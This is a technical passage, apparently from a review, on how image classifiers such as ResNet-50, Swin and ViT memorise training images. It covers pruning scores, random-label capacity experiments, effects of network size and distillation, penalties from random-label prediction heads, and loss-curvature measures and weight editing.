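It is uncertain how far results with EL2N apply to memorised images. Sorscher and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.7 between EL2N and the memorisation scores on ImageNet. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, who proposed EL2N in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021), found no correlation between the two for ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-100.

Keeping the hardest images is riskier when some labels are wrong. *Data Pruning* (2026) reports that, in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with many false labels, accuracy collapsed when the easiest images were removed first. Removing the hardest images first largely solved the problem, because the mislabelled images were then the first to be removed.

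He, Yang and colleagues tried to separate useful hard images from mislabelled ones in ImageNet. They recorded the probability that a Swin Transformer gave to the correct label after each training pass, calculated its standard deviation over every ten successive passes, and averaged these deviations over training. The average is low for easy images, whose probability soon becomes high and steady, and for images the network never learns, whose probability stays near zero. Discarding the quarter of ImageNet with the lowest averages left accuracy at 79.54%, compared with 79.58% on the full dataset.

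Many of the hard images that this method discards look mislabelled, such as a cowboy boot labelled "buckle" with only a small buckle in view. The hard images that it keeps are unusual but recognisable, such as black swans among white ones. The method therefore roughly separates mislabelled images from unusual ones, which Feldman and Zhang's score cannot do, but it relies on the network failing to fit the wrong labels. If the network memorised those labels halfway through training, the probability it gave them would change, and the method might keep the mislabelled images.

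Combining difficulty with this kind of uncertainty also helps when very little data remains. *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty* (2025) reports 60.0% accuracy after discarding 90% of ImageNet, compared with 73.1% for the full dataset. This is far better than earlier methods, but the 13-point drop again suggests that removing many images together lowers accuracy even when each is redundant on its own.

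The memorisation score is not a practical way to save computing time, because calculating it takes thousands of training runs. Even rankings that are quicker to calculate rarely justify the time they take. Liu and Han compared methods on ImageNet at about 18 hours of processor time each. Training on all the images for fewer passes reached 66.17% accuracy, and training on a random subset with equal numbers of images from each class reached 65.83%. Herding, which picks images whose average features match those of their class, reached 64.12% and spent 5.45 of its hours choosing the images.

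## Network size and the capacity to memorise

Feldman and Zhang measured how much a ResNet-50 memorises when most of the labels are correct. Researchers usually measure the most a network can memorise by training it on random labels, which give it no general pattern to learn.

### Random labels on ImageNet

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave every ImageNet training image a label drawn at random from the 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, with the settings they had used for the true labels. Without data augmentation, dropout or weight decay, it reached 95.20% training accuracy and 0.11% test accuracy, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. With regularisation of this kind, training accuracy on random labels was still about 90%.

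The average memorisation score in the first run must have been about 0.95, because a network cannot predict a random label without training on it. The average was about 0.35 for the ResNet-50 that Carlini and colleagues trained on true labels, because training on the other images was often enough to predict an image's label.

The result was a problem for the usual explanations of why networks work on new images. One of them relies on a quantity called Rademacher complexity. For *n* images with random labels σᵢ of +1 or −1, it is the average of the highest value of

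(1/n) × Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ)

that any network *h* of a given design can reach, where h(xᵢ) is the network's answer for image *i*. If it is small, the design cannot fit noise, and theory then guarantees that training and test accuracy will be close. A design that can fit any labels has a complexity of about 1, and the guarantee becomes worthless. Yet the same designs reach good test accuracy on true labels.

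Random labels therefore show that a network has the capacity to memorise, but not how much of that capacity it uses when the labels are correct. In an experiment closer to ordinary training, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels and varied the proportion. The networks always fitted the whole training set, and test accuracy fell steadily as the proportion of random labels rose. The networks evidently learned general features from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

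In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) repeated the ImageNet experiment, training Inception v3 for 250 passes over the data. They recorded which connections in the last layer contributed strongly to its outputs, and measured how much this differed between classes. The average difference was 0.0081 for an untrained network, 0.0115 after training on random labels and 0.3650 after training on true labels. They concluded that the network trained on random labels had learned nothing meaningful about the classes.

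This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence about memorisation. Khaitan and Banerjee analysed the version of each network with the highest validation accuracy. With random labels, validation accuracy never rises above chance, so the version they analysed could be from early in training and have memorised very little. Three other ways of measuring the difference between classes also gave inconsistent results. Khaitan and Banerjee did not train ResNet-50 or a vision transformer on random labels because it would have taken too much compute.

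### How many labels fit into a network

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can assign any labels to *n* images of *d* numbers each. For ImageNet at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels, that is about 2.7 million weights, while ResNet-50 has roughly 25 million. But the proof only shows that suitable weights exist, and training might not find them.

Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, measured how many images a network can learn to fit through training. They trained a network on a small set of images. Whenever it labelled all of them correctly, they started again from new random weights with a larger set. The network's capacity was the largest set it could fit perfectly. Most experiments used 20 million images in ten classes, made by an image generator to resemble ImageNet photographs.

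The networks fitted far fewer randomly labelled images than they had weights. The number they could fit grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, and adding layers increased it more than widening existing layers did. Convolutional networks could fit more correctly labelled images than they had weights, because one general feature accounts for many labels.

When Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues merged CIFAR-100's labels into fewer classes, true labels became easier to fit and random labels became harder. They suggest that with few classes, random labelling forces the network to give the same label to many images that look nothing alike. Random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, may therefore be easier to fit than one would expect from experiments with ten classes.

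Data augmentation uses up capacity because the network has to give the same answer for every altered version of an image. In *Déjà Vu*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise whether an image belonged to an arbitrary set chosen from 15 million small pictures. Without augmentation, a network with 300,000 weights could do this with 90% accuracy for a set of 20,000 pictures. With mirroring and one-pixel shifts, it could do so for only 10,000. Each picture then had 18 versions, so capacity fell by much less than it would have if the network had needed to store every version separately.

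They also compared the size of the set with the information needed to specify it. Picking out *n* pictures from *N* takes about

n × log₂(N/n) + 1.44n bits.

For 20,000 out of 15 million, this comes to 220,000 bits, or a little under one bit per weight. Accuracy began to fall when the number of bits roughly equalled the number of weights. In ImageNet, a random label from 1,000 classes contains about 10 bits, so 1.28 million labels contain 12.8 million bits, or half a bit for each weight of a ResNet-50. By this rough standard, a ResNet-50 could memorise random labels for the whole of ImageNet, though augmentation would reduce the margin.

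### Capacity and training time on CIFAR-10

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) compared three tasks on CIFAR-10: the true labels, random labels on the real images, and labels on images of random pixels. They trained a small convolutional network at eight widths on between 3,125 and 50,000 images.

Networks of most widths could fit the true labels. Fitting random labels required wider networks as the training set grew, and fitting random pixels required the widest. With the batch size held fixed, doubling the training set multiplied the necessary width by about 1.3 for random labels, 1.4 to 1.6 for random pixels and 1.15 to 1.3 for true labels. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so fitting twice as many random labels took about 1.7 times as many weights. This is close to the proportional growth that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found.

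Attri and Guth then looked at how networks that had memorised the same labels behave on new images. They trained 20 networks on each task, changing only the initial weights, and measured disagreement as

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is the entropy of a set of class probabilities, which is zero when one class has all the probability. If all 20 networks are certain of the same class, both terms are zero. If they are certain of different classes, the second term is still zero but the first is large.

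With true labels, disagreement between the networks stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images, but on test images they gave different answers with increasing confidence. With random pixels, they disagreed about as much as if each network's top class had been chosen at random, which was somewhat more than with random labels.

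Memorising a label fixes a network's answer for that image, but its answers on new images depend largely on its initial weights. These networks therefore don't work like a table that returns the label of the most similar training image. If they did, and measured similarity in the same way, they would also agree on new images. Feldman's argument requires that memorising an image improves predictions on similar new ones. Random labels can't test this, because the new images have no correct label.

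The training times are harder to explain. Attri and Guth counted the passes a wide network needed to reach 95% training accuracy on *n* images, and found that

t = a + b/n

described the results well. The value of *b* was nearly the same for all three tasks, between 72,000 and 78,000. The table uses 75,000.

| Task | a | Passes for 3,125 images | Passes for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
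| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

For random labels, the calculation is 34.7 + 75,000/3,125 = 58.7 passes for the small set and 34.7 + 75,000/50,000 = 36.2 for the large one. The network needs to train on each image fewer times when there are more images to memorise. This is surprising because one random label contains no information about another, whereas with true labels each extra picture of a horse helps the network recognise the others.

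The cause is unknown. Counting updates to the weights instead of passes suggests one possibility. Each batch had 108 images, so a pass took *n*/108 updates, and multiplying the formula by this gives

updates = (a/108) × n + b/108.

The last term is about 700 updates, whatever the task or the number of images. Training may therefore have a start-up phase of fixed length, which takes 24 passes over 3,125 images but only one and a half over 50,000. If so, this difference in passes could arise even if learning one image did not make others easier to learn.

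A second set of runs fits this only partly. Attri and Guth raised the batch size and the learning rate in proportion to the training set, so the number of updates per pass stayed the same but each update was larger. The number of passes still fell for true and random labels, which might happen if the start-up phase depends on the total size of the updates. For random pixels, though, the advantage disappeared, and networks with 12,500 or more images did not finish memorising them within 100 passes. Attri and Guth ran each setting only once and offer the formula as a description of their data, so extrapolating it to ImageNet would be unwise.

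In earlier experiments by Sablayrolles and colleagues, ResNet-101 and VGG-16 needed about the same number of passes to memorise 10,000 photographs as 100,000. This need not conflict with the formula, because with *b* at 75,000 the difference between the two set sizes would be only about seven passes, and *b* may differ for much larger networks.

### Do larger networks memorise more?

Larger networks do not always memorise more when the labels are correct. Lukasik and colleagues estimated memorisation scores for networks of different sizes by training 400 networks of each size, each on a random 70% of the data. On CIFAR-100, the average score rose with depth up to 20 layers (ResNet-20) and then fell slightly. On ImageNet, the average score rose with width across all five versions they tested of MobileNet, a convolutional network designed for phones.

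Both results follow from the two terms of the score, accuracy on images in training minus accuracy on images left out. Larger networks do better on both. As long as the first term grows faster, the average score rises. Once the first term reaches 100% it cannot grow any more, and further improvement on left-out images lowers the score. The CIFAR-100 networks reached that point and the ImageNet ones did not. The accuracies that Lukasik and colleagues report for ordinary training on CIFAR-100 follow the same pattern:

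| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| ResNet-14 | 82% | 65% | 17 |
| ResNet-20 | 90% | 67% | 23 |
| ResNet-32 | 98% | 69% | 29 |
| ResNet-44 | 100% | 71% | 29 |
| ResNet-56 | 100% | 71% | 29 |
| ResNet-110 | 100% | 73% | 27 |

Here the difference peaks at a larger network size than the average score did. This is probably because the networks used to estimate the scores had fewer images to fit, so even smaller networks could fit nearly all of them.

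The direction of the trend on ImageNet therefore depends on the training method as well as on size. Carlini and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 to 100% training accuracy. A larger network trained the same way would have a lower average score if its test accuracy were higher. But a larger network could have a higher average score if heavy augmentation or short training kept its training accuracy below 100%.

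Lukasik and colleagues illustrate the fall in memorisation scores with an artificial problem. Points of one class form a ring, and points of the other class surround it, except for a few outliers in the middle of the ring. When the researchers left one outlier out of training, a network with one hidden layer drew separate regions around the remaining outliers and misclassified the missing one. A network with four hidden layers drew a single connected region that included the missing point. Because the deeper network could classify a missing outlier by learning from the others, each outlier had a lower memorisation score.

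### Images that larger networks memorise more

The average conceals opposite changes in single images. As the networks grew, more images had scores near 0, but more also had scores near 1. Lukasik and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-100 training images by how their scores changed with depth, ignoring changes below a threshold:

| Change in score as depth increases | Threshold 0.05 | Threshold 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
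| Roughly constant | 24.3% | 39.5% |
| Rising | 17.5% | 29.8% |
| Falling | 14.5% | 10.5% |
| Rising, then falling | 31.6% | 18.7% |
| Other | 12.1% | 1.6% |

The shares depend strongly on the threshold, partly because of random error. For any given image, only about 120 of the 400 networks were trained without it, so the standard error of a score can be almost 0.05. With either threshold, fewer than half the images followed a regular pattern in which the score fell at any stage, although the paper's summary describes falling scores as the most common case.

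Images with constant scores were mostly easy ones that no network needed to memorise. Those with falling scores were difficult but correctly labelled. Many of those with rising scores were mislabelled or had two defensible labels. The predicted probabilities below show how this happens for particular images. They seem to come from networks that had not trained on the image, because networks of both sizes fitted these images when trained on them.

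| Label in CIFAR-100 | ResNet-20, probability of label | ResNet-110, probability of label | ResNet-110's first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.22 | 0.86 | Plain |
| Squirrel | 0.36 | 0.91 | Squirrel |
| Willow tree | 0.74 | 0.20 | Forest |
| Telephone | 0.50 | 0.09 | Television |

The willow tree stands in what could reasonably be called a forest. Assuming networks always label the image correctly after training on it, its memorisation score is about 0.26 for ResNet-20 and 0.80 for ResNet-110. The larger network memorises the image because training on other images makes it more likely to predict a different label, not because it has spare capacity. Lukasik and colleagues found similar cases on ImageNet, including a photograph of a dog labelled "tent". They suggest that a group of images may be poorly labelled if its average score rises with network size.

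The set of memorised images can also change with the size of the network. A photo of a squirrel that a small network has to memorise may be an ordinary example for a large one, while a photo of a willow tree may be ordinary for the small network and memorised by the large one. Feldman and Zhang's list of memorised ImageNet images therefore strictly applies only to ResNet-50, trained the way they trained it.

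### Distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to match the class probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. For a bowl that looks like a plate, the teacher might give "bowl" 0.7 and "plate" 0.2, whereas the dataset's label gives "bowl" everything. Lukasik and colleagues used a ResNet-110 as the teacher and trained it on the same images as the student. These are the CIFAR-100 accuracies:

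| Student | Training accuracy, ordinary | Training accuracy, distilled | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 90% | 78% | 67% | 64% |
| ResNet-32 | 98% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| ResNet-44 | 100% | 98% | 71% | 74% |
| ResNet-56 | 100% | 99% | 71% | 75% |

Distillation lowered training accuracy and raised test accuracy for the three larger students, and both changes reduced the average memorisation score. For ResNet-20, distillation lowered both training and test accuracy, though a ResNet-56 teacher raised its test accuracy to 71%.

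The reduction was concentrated in the images that larger networks memorise more. Among the images that a distilled ResNet-32 memorised less than an ordinary one, 97.2% had memorisation scores that rose with network size, compared with 17.5% of all training images. Many of these images are ambiguous or mislabelled, so the result need not conflict with Feldman's theory, under which memorising a wrong label is useful only when no other image contradicts it. Lukasik and colleagues suggest that memorising such images less allows the student to do better on easier ones. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the teacher's probabilities also indicate which classes resemble each other, and that could improve test accuracy by itself.

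Memorisation also fell when a ResNet-32 learned from another ResNet-32, so the teacher does not have to be larger. However, distillation does not necessarily remove a contributor's marks, which stayed detectable on CIFAR-100 under SELENA, a defence based on distillation.

### ResNet-50 and Swin Transformer

*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that on CIFAR-100, memorisation scores for Swin-T (the smallest standard Swin Transformer) and ViT-Small (a plain vision transformer) were distributed much like those Feldman and Zhang published for ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, both transformers memorised slightly less than a ResNet-18. Similar distributions don't prove that the networks memorise the same images, and the ResNet-50 scores came from an earlier study with its own training settings.

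Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does a Deep Learning Model Architecture Impact Its Privacy?*, trained ResNet-50 and Swin-T with the same settings and applied the likelihood-ratio attack to both. The networks were similar in size, with 23.5 and 27.5 million weights respectively in this experiment.

| Dataset | Network | Test accuracy | True positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
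| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 87.2% | 3.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Swin-T | 86.3% | 3.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 56.3% | 23.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | Swin-T | 60.0% | 28.52% |

Training images were easier to detect in Swin-T than in ResNet-50, and the difference was clear on CIFAR-100. But all the networks had more than 99% training accuracy, so the average memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 must have been about 0.43 for ResNet-50 and slightly lower, about 0.40, for Swin-T. The two measures can disagree because the attack used to detect training images also responds to changes in confidence.

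Attention is not needed for the higher detection rate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt-T, which shares many design details with transformers but uses convolution instead of attention. On CIFAR-10, a simpler attack was right 63.9% of the time for ResNet-50, 69.0% for Swin-T and 74.7% for ConvNeXt-T, compared with 50% for random guessing. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the activation functions, the first layers and the type of normalisation. The shared training settings may also have mattered, because they follow modern practice for transformers, and a ResNet-50 trained in its usual way could behave differently.

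Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that convolutional networks fitted more images than vision transformers with the same number of weights, even when the labels were random. However, they tested plain vision transformers, and the result may not fully apply to Swin, whose small windows give it some of convolution's focus on nearby pixels. ResNet-50 might be able to memorise more random labels than a Swin Transformer of the same size, but this would not show which of them memorises more of ImageNet with its true labels. Comparing them on that would require estimating Swin's memorisation scores on ImageNet with the same subsets and similar training accuracy as for ResNet-50.

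## Suppressing memorisation in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet

Training a network on random labels shows how much it can memorise, but makes it useless as a classifier. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues kept the true labels and gave every training image a second, random one. They added an output layer trained to predict the random labels from the network's features. Penalising the network for features that made these labels predictable raised test accuracy on ImageNet but lowered it on CIFAR-100.

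### Two output layers

The main network was ViT-B/32, a plain vision transformer that cuts each image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and processes them in 12 layers. It trained for 90 passes over ImageNet. Each image had a random label that was drawn from 100,000 possibilities and stayed the same throughout training, so about 13 images shared each label and a guess would be right 0.001% of the time.

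Let *p* be the probability that the ordinary output layer gives to an image's true class, and *q* the probability that the added layer gives to its random label. Training uses three losses:

| Loss | Purpose | Part of the network it trains |
|---|---|---|
| −log *p* | Predict the class | Features and ordinary output layer |
| −log *q* | Predict the random label | Added layer only |
| −λ log(1 − *q*) | Hide the random label | Features only |

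The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When it is zero, the added layer measures the features without affecting them. When it is positive, the added layer and the features work against each other. (The published formula for the penalty lacks the minus sign, but lowering that version would make the random labels easier to predict.)

The penalty acts mostly on images whose random labels the added layer already predicts with confidence. Its derivative with respect to the layer's raw output for the random label is λ*q*. When the layer predicts at chance, *q* is about 0.00001, so even λ = 10,000 gives a derivative of only 0.1. This may partly explain why the useful values of λ on ImageNet are so large.

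### What the added layer can read

Without the penalty, the network reached about 93% training accuracy, and the added layer predicted about 70% of the random labels, even though the features had not been trained to encode them. Random-label accuracy began to rise slightly before the 20th pass, when training and test accuracy started to diverge.

The added layer probably does not do the memorising itself, despite its size. The features consist of 768 numbers, so the layer has about 77 million weights, nearly as many as the transformer, but it could not learn the random labels from the features of an untrained network. When Becker and colleagues attached such a layer after each of the 12 transformer layers, random-label accuracy was close to zero after the first and rose with depth. Early features contain a lot of detail about each photograph, but not in a form that a single output layer can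 use to tell a million images apart.

Even so, the 70% figure depends on the test setup and is not an absolute amount of memorisation. It was higher when every image had its own random label, and also when the added part had a hidden layer. Comparisons between networks are more reliable. Across WideResNets of different widths on CIFAR-100, random-label accuracy correlated at 0.93 with the training accuracy that the same designs reached when Becker and colleagues trained them entirely on random labels.

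A well-trained network may give any photograph distinctive features, even one it has never processed. A further control could test this by training one added layer to predict random labels from the features of the 50,000 validation images, and another to do the same from the features of 50,000 training images. If both layers learned the labels equally well, random-label accuracy would measure how distinct the features are and would not depend on the network having trained on the images.

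### The effect of the penalty on ImageNet

Strong penalties reduced random-label accuracy to chance. Test accuracy peaked at 68.5% with λ = 10,000, a gain of 1.5 points, while training accuracy fell. With ten added layers, each with its own set of random labels, test accuracy rose to 69.2%.

To check that the gain came from hiding the random labels, Becker and colleagues reshuffled them before every pass, so the added layer had nothing stable to learn. Test accuracy then did not improve at any penalty strength, and it fell at the highest ones. This is good evidence that the fixed labels matter. But reshuffling also weakens the penalty, because *q* stays very small when the added layer can only predict at chance. A fairer comparison would use a disturbance as strong as the original penalty but unrelated to memorisation.

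The penalty might also have worked only against the added layer used during training. To test this, Becker and colleagues froze the features of a penalised network and trained a new added layer on them with the same random labels. The new layer predicted 14.65% of the labels correctly, compared with about 70% without the penalty. (They give λ as 10⁻⁴ for this test, probably a misprint for 10⁴.) The penalty had removed most of the readable information, but the new layer still did far better than guessing.

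### Where the penalty does not help

The gain depended on the training data:

| Training data | Training examples per class | Effect of the penalty on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | About 1,280 | Up to 1.5 points higher |
| Random subsets, 5% to 50% of ImageNet | 64 to 640 | No gain on small subsets |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | Lower, even with weak penalties |
| ImageNet-LT, small classes | Under 80 | Classes no longer learned |
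| ImageNet-LT, larger classes | Over 80 | Sometimes higher, sometimes not |

ImageNet-LT is a subset of ImageNet in which some classes have over 1,000 training images and others have only a few. The CIFAR-100 result held for both a WideResNet-16-4 and a small vision transformer, so the type of network is not the cause.

Becker and colleagues explain the pattern by how densely the training set covers each kind of image. The penalty discourages features specific to one image, so the network has to rely on features that the images of a class share. These are likely to be real properties of the class when there are many images, but may be accidental when there are few. If the only three pictures of an unusual teapot all include a checked tablecloth, a network might learn to recognise the teapot by the tablecloth. A network that had memorised the three pictures could still correctly label a new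 one with a different background if it resembled one of them closely enough.

The ImageNet subsets are the best evidence for this. They have the same classes and kinds of photograph as the full dataset, and about the same rate of wrong labels, so the amount of data is the obvious cause of the difference. The smaller subsets also had higher random-label accuracy but did not gain most from the penalty, which suggests that memorisation does not always do harm.

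The CIFAR-100 results fit Feldman's long-tail theory less well. In that theory, the harm from not memorising comes from rare training images that the network gets wrong, but the penalised WideResNet still labelled more than 99.9% of its training images correctly. The penalty must have made the features worse in some other way, perhaps by weakening the link between fitting a training image and recognising similar new ones. Some of the harm also came from near-duplicates shared by the training and test sets, because memorising a training image helps the network classify its near-duplicate. The penalty did less damage on ciFAIR-100, which replaces the duplicated test images with new photographs.

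The number of examples per class is also only a rough guide to density. The penalty did not improve RoBERTa, a language model, on Yahoo! Answers, whose standard version has 140,000 training texts in each of ten classes. A class as broad as "health" may still contain many rare kinds of question, but then the explanation can't predict where the penalty will help without a way to measure density.

### A conflict with small classes

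The ImageNet-LT result may simply reflect that the penalty discourages the features from revealing an image's class, most strongly when the class is small. In a class of *k* images, knowing the class alone lets the added layer guess the random label correctly about once in *k* attempts, compared with once in 100,000 without it. Revealing the class therefore incurs a penalty of about λ/*k* per image.

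Becker and colleagues used λ = 100,000 for this test, ten times the best value on ordinary ImageNet. The penalty would be about 1,250 for a class of 80 images and about 83 for a class of 1,200. Guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes gives a classification loss of only 6.9. The added layer evidently does not learn these links fully, or the network would have failed on the large classes too. But the conflict is 15 times as strong in the small class, and it would exist even if memorisation were useless there.

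Becker and Risse (2024) avoided the problem in an earlier design, described in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*. They gave each class its own added layer, so that knowing the class did not help to predict the random label. Their penalty pushed the predictions towards equal probabilities for all ten random labels. On CIFAR-100, it reduced memorisation but did not improve test accuracy. They note that the design does not scale efficiently to many classes, which may be why the ImageNet experiments use a single added layer.

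The conflict explains the other results less easily. In the main CIFAR-100 test with the WideResNet, λ was at most 100, which gives a penalty of 0.2 for a class of 500 images, and accuracy fell under much weaker penalties. On the subsets of ImageNet, the conflict is small at low values of λ, yet no value helped the small subsets. The sampling explanation therefore remains plausible, though ImageNet-LT adds less support than it seems to. Repeating the ImageNet-LT test at several penalty strengths, or with a separate added layer for each class, would show whether 80 images is a real threshold.

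### Wrong labels and ordinary regularisation

Becker and colleagues also trained ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with 10% of the labels replaced at random. The penalty reduced accuracy on the wrong labels, while accuracy on the intact labels stayed high. Test accuracy peaked at λ = 100,000. The penalty also improved test accuracy substantially with up to 40% of the labels replaced.

This is consistent with the sampling explanation but would be expected without it, because a method that makes wrong labels harder to fit should help whenever there are many of them. Some of the 1.5-point gain on ordinary ImageNet may come from the same effect, since the dataset contains mislabelled photographs and many more with two defensible labels. The penalty would then help partly by making the network ignore images it should not learn from.

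Ordinary regularisation had similar effects. Becker and colleagues tested dropout, weight decay and label smoothing, which trains the network towards a probability of, say, 0.9 for the given label and spreads the rest over the other classes. On ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, all three lowered both random-label accuracy and accuracy on the wrong labels, and weight decay could bring both close to zero. They improved test accuracy about as much as the penalty did. The penalty's main advantage is that researchers can apply it to a chosen layer. Mixup lowered random-label accuracy on CIFAR-100, but much of it remained even at high strength. This is consistent with Chen and Pattabiraman's finding that they could still detect marked images despite mixup.

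The gain on ImageNet may therefore depend as much on the original network as on memorisation. Before the penalty, ViT-B/32 had a test accuracy of only 67%, 26 points below its training accuracy, and horizontal flipping was the only augmentation. The smallest Swin Transformer reaches 81.3%, and large vision transformers pretrained on other photographs reach almost 89%. Such networks already train with stronger regularisation or far more data, so a penalty on memorisation might add little, or even remove something useful. The penalty's effect on a strong ImageNet classifier is still unknown, though Becker and colleagues did not design it to set accuracy records.

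### Memorisation moves to earlier layers

Becker and Risse had warned that a penalty on the last layer might push memorisation into earlier layers, and this happened on ImageNet. Random-label accuracy fell sharply when measured after layer 12 and fell less after layers 10 and 11, but it rose after layers 2 to 6. Becker and colleagues suggest that the network now converts details of single images into class information earlier, before the penalised layer can detect them. Results from ordinary output layers attached along the network support this. Those at earlier layers predicted the class more accurately than before, and those at layers 10 and 11 had higher test accuracy than the one at layer 12.

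They then penalised all 12 layers at once. Random-label accuracy fell at every layer, but test accuracy did not improve. When they penalised only layer 8, random-label accuracy was close to zero at that layer and recovered quickly in the following layers, yet test accuracy rose about as much as when they penalised layer 12.

These two results fit poorly with the idea that the network does better *because* it memorises less. Test accuracy rose in a network that could still memorise in its final layers, but not in one that memorised little in any layer. Becker and colleagues suggest that a penalty on every layer is too harsh, since early layers may need details of single images to build general features. They may be right, but then random-label accuracy alone does not predict whether test accuracy will rise. Layers added inside the transformer layers also detected some memorisation that remained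 even after the penalty on all 12.

### What the memorisation score measures

For each CIFAR-100 training image, Becker and colleagues averaged random-label accuracy over 50 networks and compared it with the image's memorisation score. The correlation was 0.08, so either measure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. Noise does not explain the low correlation, because independent estimates of an image's random-label accuracy had a correlation of about 0.9.

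Becker and colleagues conclude that the memorisation score does not directly measure memorisation. Networks fit nearly all CIFAR-100 training images, so differences in score mainly reflect generalisation, meaning how well the rest of the dataset predicts each label. The score also misses memorised near-copies. Random labels do not have this problem, because other images do not help predict them.

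A defender of the score can accept all of this. If networks label a camel-shaped teapot correctly every time after training on it but only 20% of the time without it, they must have retained something from that photograph that accounts for the difference. The better the other images predict its label, the less the network has to memorise. An ordinary teapot may have equally distinctive features, and an added layer may learn its random label just as easily, but the network does not need those details to label it a teapot. On this view, random-label accuracy measures how much information about single images is available in the features, while the score measures how much the network depends on having trained on an image, so there is no reason to expect the two to agree.

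The penalty is a useful test because it changes the two measures differently. The average memorisation score equals the gap between training and test accuracy. On ImageNet, training accuracy apparently stayed above 90% at λ = 10,000, so the average score fell from about 0.26 to no less than 0.21, even though most of the random labels had become unreadable. On CIFAR-100, training accuracy hardly changed and test accuracy fell, so the average score must have risen, which means the penalty increased memorisation by Feldman's definition.

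An independent measure of memorisation also changed little, which weakens the case for taking this result as further proof that the score tracks generalisation. Becker and colleagues trained a small network to judge from the ImageNet classifier's outputs whether an image had been in its training set. This attack was right 64.27% of the time without the penalty and 62.27% with it, compared with 50% for guessing. The penalty therefore reduced the attack's advantage over guessing by about a seventh. The reduction should have been larger if the penalty had removed most of what the classifier retained about its training images. The attack was simple, so this is not conclusive, but it suggests that the penalty removes one readable form of memorisation and leaves much of the rest.

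The penalty might be even less effective against a contributor's marks. The 125 teapots with the same stripes would all have different random labels, so recognising the stripes would help the added layer very little, and the penalty would do little to make the network ignore them.

### Loss curvature as a cheaper sign

Random-label accuracy for single images still takes dozens of networks, and memorisation scores take hundreds or thousands. The curvature measure of Garg and colleagues takes one. For an image *x*, it is the average of

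‖∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)‖²,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, *v* is a random pattern of +1s and −1s, and *h* is 0.001 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They used ten patterns and averaged the results over the whole of training. A measurement at the end would be misleading, because curvature rises until the network has fitted the images and then falls. By that stage the network is so confident that small changes to the pixels hardly affect the loss.

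On CIFAR-100, curvature had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with the memorisation scores, somewhat higher than on ImageNet. In a more informative test, with 1% of the images deliberately mislabelled, a random mislabelled image had higher curvature than a random correctly labelled one 97.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 90.9% on CIFAR-100. With 10% mislabelled, the figures fell to 92.9% and 84.3%, slightly below those of Confident Learning, a method designed to find label errors.

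Curvature may be less useful for ranking the images a network has memorised. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied image generators and found that curvature on training images separates from curvature on validation images as a model begins to memorise. But the curvature around a single image did not reflect how many copies of it were in the training set.

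### Editing memorised labels out of the weights

Curvature can also locate memorisation in the weights of a trained network. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, trained a ViT-Base with 16-by-16-pixel patches on ImageNet for 300 epochs, with 10% of the labels replaced at random. They then removed the parts of certain weight matrices that mattered least to the loss on average.

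Although a memorised image has high curvature, it depends on its own direction in the space of weights, so that direction has low curvature when averaged over many images. Directions that many images share have high average curvature. For example, if one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single image and zero for 9,999 others, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 10,000, their average curvatures are 0.01 and 1.

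The edit has four steps:

1. Run 10,000 training images through the network. For a weight matrix W, record the activations *a* that enter it and the gradients *g* of the loss at its output.
2. Average the products *aaᵀ* and *ggᵀ* over the images. Find the eigenvectors *vⱼ* of the first average and *uᵢ* of the second, with eigenvalues *βⱼ* and *αᵢ*. These are the main directions in which the activations and the gradients vary.
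3. Write W as a sum of components *cᵢⱼuᵢvⱼᵀ*, where *cᵢⱼ* = *uᵢᵀWvⱼ*. The curvature of each component is approximately *αᵢβⱼ*.
4. Keep the components with the highest curvature until they make up 75% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

The step that measures curvature uses labels drawn from the network's own predictions instead of the images' labels. The edit worked best when applied to the fully connected parts of the first and last transformer layers together. Merullo and colleagues compared it with a simpler edit that uses singular value decomposition to keep only the largest components of the weight matrices themselves.

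| Network | Random labels reproduced | True labels predicted for the same images | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Largest components kept | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| High-curvature components kept | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

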